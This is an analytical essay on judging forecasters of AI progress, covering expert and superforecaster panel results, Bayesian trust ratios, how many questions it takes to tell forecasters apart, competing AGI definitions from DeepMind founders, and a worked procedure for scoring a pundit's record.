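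These answers also help in judging other people's claims. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy" at almost the same time as the panel gave its answers, which show that his view was an extreme version of a common one and that Schmidt deserves credit for disagreeing with most experts. Without the panel, a reader in 2026 might assume that every expert except Marcus had seen the breakthrough coming. Few other public predictions have such a well-dated forecast to compare them with.

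### Experts and superforecasters draw closer

In 2022 the superforecasters were clearly more sceptical about AI than the experts. By 2026 most of that gap had disappeared, and on some questions the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. For example, they predicted that AI would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while the experts predicted 2030 and the public 2037.

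The institute defined AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panellists agree that such a system exists. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050.

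Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, their 50% date is later. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on the assumption, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and 62.5% is halfway between the experts' two figures, which puts the date at around 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but about 2057 is a better figure than 2050 for comparing the panel with an AI company leader.

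The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show who changed their minds. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters started lower than the experts, so they had more room to rise, but people with their forecasting reputation should also move towards the evidence.

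Forecasters can predict an early AI win without having great faith in AI, though. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Many superforecasters said the benchmark's design made an early AI win likely, for instance because so many AI systems take the test that one might eventually win by chance. The parity announcement of July 2026 makes even the superforecasters' date look cautious. Their reasons still matter, because a reader who saw only the date would overestimate how much AI progress they were predicting.

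Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between the groups. Most of the panel rejected the dates of 2026 to 2029 that prominent company leaders had given for human-level or superhuman AI. Todd also thinks the leaders have been too optimistic, but he thinks the panel has been too pessimistic by a much wider margin.

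### The organisers' choices

Participants in a panel don't pick their own questions, but the institute still has to pick them, and it takes ideas from research papers, prediction platforms, AI leaders' writings, its academic advisers and the panellists themselves. All of these sources favour topics that people are already discussing, and people discuss a benchmark most when scores on it are changing. New benchmarks also tend to start with very low scores, because a test that AI already passes is of little use. This leaves far more room for a forecast to be too low than too high.

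Forecasters don't always underestimate results on questions like these. Epoch AI found that in the survey Cotra answered, forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasts for Cybench, a test of computer hacking skills, were much too low. The participants had volunteered for a survey about rapid AI progress, so they probably followed the subject closely. On FrontierMath, at least, these volunteers did better than a carefully chosen panel of experts.

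The mix of subjects can also decide which group wins. Suppose the four AI results from the 2022 tournament had been yes/no questions, with the experts ahead by 0.235 on the Brier scale. To tie over all 38 questions, the experts would have to trail by about 0.028 on the other 34. If half the questions had been about AI, with the same average gaps, the experts would have led by about 0.10 overall. The tie therefore depends on the mix of questions, and someone deciding whom to trust about AI would learn more from the AI questions alone.

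Organisers can also remove questions after seeing the answers. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI use in school lessons because many panellists had misunderstood it. Their decision was sensible and they disclosed it, but a less careful organiser could give the same reason to hide an embarrassing forecast.

### Volunteers and wording

Joining a panel is voluntary. The institute's lists contained about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them, or 7%, completed at least one survey. Others came through recommendations from people the institute had invited. The number of experts who finished each survey fell by 23% from the first to the second, then stayed nearly stable.

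Respondents differed from the people invited in two ways that could affect their views of AI. In the first survey, 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose members often work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving some answers more weight, which brought the share with Effective Altruism ties to 12% and the share at top labs to 16%. Their main conclusions did not change.

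Weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers measured. It makes each lab employee who replied count for about two, but if those who know most about unreleased models were too busy or too bound by secrecy to reply, counting their colleagues twice won't recover what they know. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different concern about surveys of AI researchers, that people optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented, but this seems a poor explanation for a median as late as 2054.

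According to the same review, the wording of a question can change the answers substantially. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap probably comes from how people interpreted the two questions. A commentator could cite either date as the view of AI researchers.

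The Forecasting Research Institute's first report had a subtler problem of this kind. It said that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked them to predict what share of the panel would describe progress as "rapid" when 2030 came. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that most will choose something else. Readers pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its wording.

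## How far a track record should change trust in an AI timeline

After seeing two forecasters' scores, a reader still has to decide how much more to trust one of them about when AGI will arrive. If both gave probabilities for the same event, probability theory gives an exact factor by which to adjust the reader's relative trust in them once the outcome is known. This is harder to apply to AI timelines because the short-term results are closely related, AGI hasn't arrived, and people disagree about what would count as AGI.

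### Trust as a ratio

Suppose a reader is choosing between two forecasters, Ines and Jon. The reader gives each a weight, which is the probability that this person's view of AI is the right one. Ines gave probability *p*₁ to what then happened, and Jon gave it *p*₂. By Bayes' theorem, Ines's new weight is her old weight times *p*₁, divided by the overall probability the reader gave to that result. Jon's new weight has the same divisor, which cancels when we compare the two:

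new trust in Ines / new trust in Jon = (old trust in Ines / old trust in Jon) × (*p*₁ / *p*₂).

If Ines gave a 60% chance to an event that happened and Jon gave it 20%, a reader who had trusted them equally should now trust Ines three times as much. These ratios multiply across questions, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of each ratio, ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂, is the difference between the two log scores, so a lead of 1.10 in total log score means a factor of 3 (ln 3 is 1.10). The Brier score can't be converted this way.

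Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, applied the rule to his own 8% probability and Yudkowsky's 16% probability that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. A gold medal would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. Without one, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.10.

A bet gives the same ratios. Suppose each man starts with $1,000, they bet at odds that imply a 12% chance of an AI winning gold, and each stakes the amount that would make his money grow fastest in the long run if his own probability were right. Yudkowsky then risks $45 to win $333. He ends up with twice as much money as Christiano if an AI wins gold, and Christiano ends up with 1.10 times as much as Yudkowsky if none does.

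One reader thought that doubling anyone's weight was far too strong, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the rule to a footnote. The objection is a good one, because the formula is exact only if one of the two views is right and the forecasts accurately reflect those views, and a hurried guess may not.

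### Four results and one surprise

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The gold medal therefore favours the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. The probabilities in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* give further factors of 2.3 for the MATH benchmark, 3.5 for MMLU and 2.2 for QuALITY. The four factors multiply to about 65, so a reader who began with equal trust in both groups would end up more than 98% sure of the experts' view.

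That is far too confident, because multiplying the factors treats the results as independent. Anyone who had learned how well AI was doing on the competition problems in MATH would also have raised their forecast for the Olympiad. The correct factor for the second result uses the probabilities each group would have given after seeing the first, and the published figures don't include them.

In the extreme case, fast AI progress would have produced all four results and slow progress none. Suppose the experts gave fast progress a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%, their averages over the four results. The four results together then favor the experts by a factor of 24.6/9.7, about 2.5, and the reader ends up 72% sure. The right factor is somewhere between 2.5 and 65, and probably much closer to 2.5, since all four results came from improvements in similar models.

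The factor also compares the experts only with the superforecasters. By the same naive multiplication, someone who had answered 50% to all four questions would beat the experts by a factor of about 31. The experts' lead over the superforecasters therefore gives little reason to accept the experts' date for AGI.

### A date that has not arrived

Suppose one person gave AGI by the end of 2026 a 30% chance and another gave it 5%. If the year ends without AGI, the first will have given that outcome 70% and the second 95%. This favours the second by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so a reader who trusted them equally would now give the second 58% of their trust and the first 42%. AGI's arrival would have favoured the first by a factor of six. If each repeated their forecast every year, it would take almost six years without AGI to offset the effect of one arrival.

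A missed date is weak evidence against someone who gave it only 30%, but much stronger evidence against someone who sounded certain. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, a pundit who said it "will" loses to the forecaster who gave it 5% by a factor of 9.5 if "will" meant 90%, but by only 2.4 if it meant 60%.

Forecasts of nuclear war show how slowly this kind of evidence builds up. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked 34 people for the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. On those averages, 25 years without nuclear war favour the specialists by a factor of 0.89/0.82, or less than 1.1. A war would have favoured the others by a factor of about 1.6. For forecasts of catastrophes, the researchers recommend the log score, which penalises confident misses more harshly.

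Forecasters who disagree about a distant date can look for nearer events on which they also disagree, but such events may be hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for claims that Yudkowsky, but not Christiano, thought very unlikely. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

### How many questions it takes

One result can shift trust a lot when two people disagree strongly. Most forecasters disagree only mildly, and then it takes many questions to tell them apart. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average, which was about the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench. Suppose also that the difference between the two forecasters' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√*n*. For the gap to equal two standard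 errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, we need

*n* = (2 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 225.

Even with 225 questions, the better forecaster's lead will fall short of the threshold by chance about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 440 questions. A gap of 0.05 needs only 36 questions to reach the threshold, but few pundits have made even that many gradable predictions.

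Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a perfect forecaster and a slightly worse one answering the same yes/no questions. Even with 100 questions, the perfect forecaster scored significantly better in fewer than half of the runs. A commenter replied that this may only show how small the difference in skill was. That is true, but a reader choosing between two well-informed people faces a similarly small difference.

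Related questions make this worse. If the differences in score on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 225 questions are worth about 18, and no number of them can be worth more than 20. Adding more AI benchmarks from the same year therefore can't settle who is the better forecaster. Questions from other years help more, because the pace of AI progress may have changed in between.

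Readers also tend to check a record after each striking result, which makes them more likely to see a lead that looks significant but is due to luck. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* presents a statistical test for results that arrive one at a time. It tests whether one forecaster is better on average, even if the other does better on some questions.

### From short questions to long ones

Forecasting skill lasted from one season to the next in the Good Judgment Project, but those questions stayed open for weeks or months, whereas an AI timeline may cover ten or twenty years.

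niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, analysed roughly 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists, with ranges of up to ten years. On any one question, forecasts generally became more accurate as the answer approached. Across different questions, though, the range made almost no difference, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.02. One likely reason is that people ask easier questions about the distant future, such as whether something dramatic will happen, and it usually doesn't. The Metaculus data also contained only the crowd's forecasts, so they can't show whether the people who did well on short questions did well on long ones.

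Tetlock and colleagues ran a more direct test, because the same people forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Proliferation specialists kept their lead over the others in forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons, though their Brier score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. Specialists in border changes and secession had no overall advantage in their subject, and errors there grew two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation. In these data, an early lead in a subject was a good sign for later forecasts in it.

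The evidence is thin. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and AI is not slow-moving. Knowing who was more skilled also did not help with the most distant dates, since the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40% and the others at 42%.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had no clear link to their views on catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test in 2030 whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over five to eight.

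### Whether AI trends say anything about AGI

Some people think a good record on AI trends supports a forecaster's timeline because the trend forecasts and the timeline depend on the same beliefs. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, mainly because four drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028. All four have kept working so far. The numbers he gave for them were mostly too low, but correcting them would move his timeline earlier.

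AGI may also be more predictable than most world events. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* suggests that a clever enough person could tell whether AGI is within easy reach, whereas nobody can fully predict a sports match because much depends on chance. If so, people who understand AI better should predict its arrival more accurately, and short-term forecasts are one of the few ways to identify those people.

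Sceptics reply that nobody has ever seen AGI arrive, so no record includes a similar event. Tetlock and colleagues describe a version of this argument in which successful forecasters simply held opinions that suited the period. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that many confident predictions of AGI have already failed. The lack of a similar event weakens the sceptics' records too, because someone who has correctly said "not this year" for ten years has never had to recognise the year in which AGI would arrive.

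Both sides are partly right, because a timeline combines a forecast of the trend with a judgment about where the trend leads. Tetlock and colleagues give an example about North Korea that can be adapted to AI. Suppose Kim and Lou both give AGI by 2030 an 18% chance and think it requires current trends to continue. Kim thinks the trends have a 90% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of producing AGI by then if they do. Lou puts those chances at 20% and 90%, respectively.

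If the trends continue, Kim will have been more accurate than Lou by a factor of 4.5. Kim would then give AGI a 20% chance and Lou would give it 90%. A reader who trusted them equally at first should now give Kim a weight of 82% and Lou 18%, which raises the reader's own estimate of AGI from 18% to about 33%, even though Kim's estimate is the lower of the two. The trends continuing is not direct evidence of whether they lead to AGI, which is what Kim and Lou now disagree about.

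A record on AI trends therefore deserves substantial weight for forecasts of the next few years, but less for a date that depends on an untested step. Forecasters can help by stating in advance how much a short-term result would change their timeline. Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI winning Olympiad gold might raise his chance of economy-transforming AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That would double the odds, which is a large change but far from proof.

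### Two dates for two kinds of AGI

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis both gave new AGI forecasts in autumn 2026. On 25 November, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or roughly late 2028 to late 2029 counting from October 2026 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

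Legg and Hassabis define AGI differently, which makes Legg seem the more optimistic of the two. Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* (an account of an earlier interview). He expected "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

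Hassabis's AGI is therefore much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and Legg still expects the same gap, he would expect full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. On comparable definitions, Hassabis expects AGI one to five years earlier than Legg does.

By 2028 a system might handle ordinary office work but fail to rediscover relativity. Legg could then claim a success, while Hassabis's forecast would still be open. Comparing their Brier scores would be meaningless, because they answered different questions. The only link between the questions is that any system that qualifies as full AGI also qualifies as minimal AGI, so a person must give minimal AGI at least as high a chance as full AGI by the same date.

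The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes splitting AGI into separate abilities, such as continual learning and long-term planning, and forecasting each one. Its author guesses that this would lead most people to expect AGI later. For instance, if AGI needs five abilities and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all five by then is 33% if they are independent, though it could be as high as 80% if one breakthrough would bring them all.

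### Assessing one pundit

These points lead to a procedure that a patient reader could follow for a single pundit.

1. Write down the timeline, including what the AI must be able to do, by when and with what probability. If the pundit used words such as "likely", choose a number for each before looking at any results.
2. Collect the pundit's predictions by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as every dated statement about AI from 2024 and 2025. Score only those whose dates have passed, and set the others aside until theirs do.
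3. For each one, find a reference forecast from the same time, such as a Metaculus average, a market price or the panel medians that LEAP publishes. Where there is none, leave the prediction unscored.
4. Group predictions that depend on the same underlying fact, and count each group once.
5. For each group, divide the probability the pundit gave to what happened by the reference's probability, and multiply the results.
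6. Shrink the product according to how much the predictions have to do with the timeline. One rough way is to raise it to a power between 0 (irrelevant) and 1 (fully relevant).
7. Use the result to adjust the weight on the pundit's timeline, and blend it with the reference's timeline.

Suppose a pundit gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and a panel gives it 20%. The reader initially gives the panel's forecast three times as much weight as the pundit's, because it combines many people's opinions, so the reader's own estimate is 30%. The pundit's record has three groups of predictions.

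| Group of predictions | Pundit | Panel | Happened? | Factor for the pundit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big gains on mathematics and coding tests | 60% | 20% | Yes | 3.0 |
| Mass layoffs because of AI | 40% | 10% | No | 0.67 |
| AI revenue above a stated level | 70% | 50% | Yes | 1.4 |

The factors multiply to 2.8. If the reader thinks the predictions are about half relevant and takes the square root, the factor is 1.67. The pundit's weight then rises from 25% to 36%, and the reader's estimate for AGI by 2030 rises from 30% to 34%, compared with 39% using the full factor of 2.8. The reader who objected to Christiano's doubling was in effect using a power of about 0.07, which would leave the estimate almost unchanged.

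The power and the starting weights are matters of judgment, so the final digit of the result isn't reliable. Still, the example suggests that a good but short record justifies moving the estimate by a few points, not adopting the pundit's 60%.

A pundit with no usable record could take a test instead. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes research in which newcomers answer real forecasting questions and get scores based on how people did on past questions. They don't need a large crowd answering at the same time, but they have to wait a month or more for the outcomes.

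### A shared list of questions

The most laborious steps would be unnecessary if pundits answered the same questions. *Improvement for pundit prediction comparisons* proposes that pundits submit questions by 1 December, that Metaculus make the questions precise during December, and that pundits register their forecasts by 1 January. A year later, anyone could compare two pundits on the questions both had answered.

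The original plan lets pundits choose which questions to answer, so they could still avoid the uncomfortable ones. Requiring everyone to answer the whole list would prevent that. Tetlock and colleagues suggest something similar for rival schools of forecasting researchers, who would take turns nominating questions they expect the other side to get wrong. Taking turns would stop an AI sceptic from filling the list with things that obviously won't happen this year, or an enthusiast from filling it with benchmarks that are already rising fast.

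A critic replied that it is already hard to get pundits to state any probabilities, and the proposal's author conceded that the plan might discourage more of them from trying. Another commenter thought a large enough cash prize would solve this, but a prize for coming first would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. The critic also doubted that pundits would answer enough questions to show who was better. If ten pundits each submitted ten questions and all of them answered all hundred, a Brier gap of 0.03 would just reach the two-standard-error threshold, assuming independent questions and the same standard deviation of 0.15. Detecting a gap of 0.02 would take more than two years.

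In a less demanding variant, pundits submit questions and privately forecast at least their own by 20 December, and the Metaculus crowd forecasts the same questions by the end of the month. Because there would be so few questions, its proposer thought it might be more meaningful to judge pundits by how close they came to the crowd than by what happened. This would reduce the role of luck, but it would be a bad rule for AI, where most forecasters have recently made the same mistake and a pundit who avoided it would have scored poorly. It would be better to publish both sets of probabilities and wait for the outcomes. Even if a pundit wrote every question, readers could then compare the pundit's forecasts with those the crowd made before anyone knew the answers.
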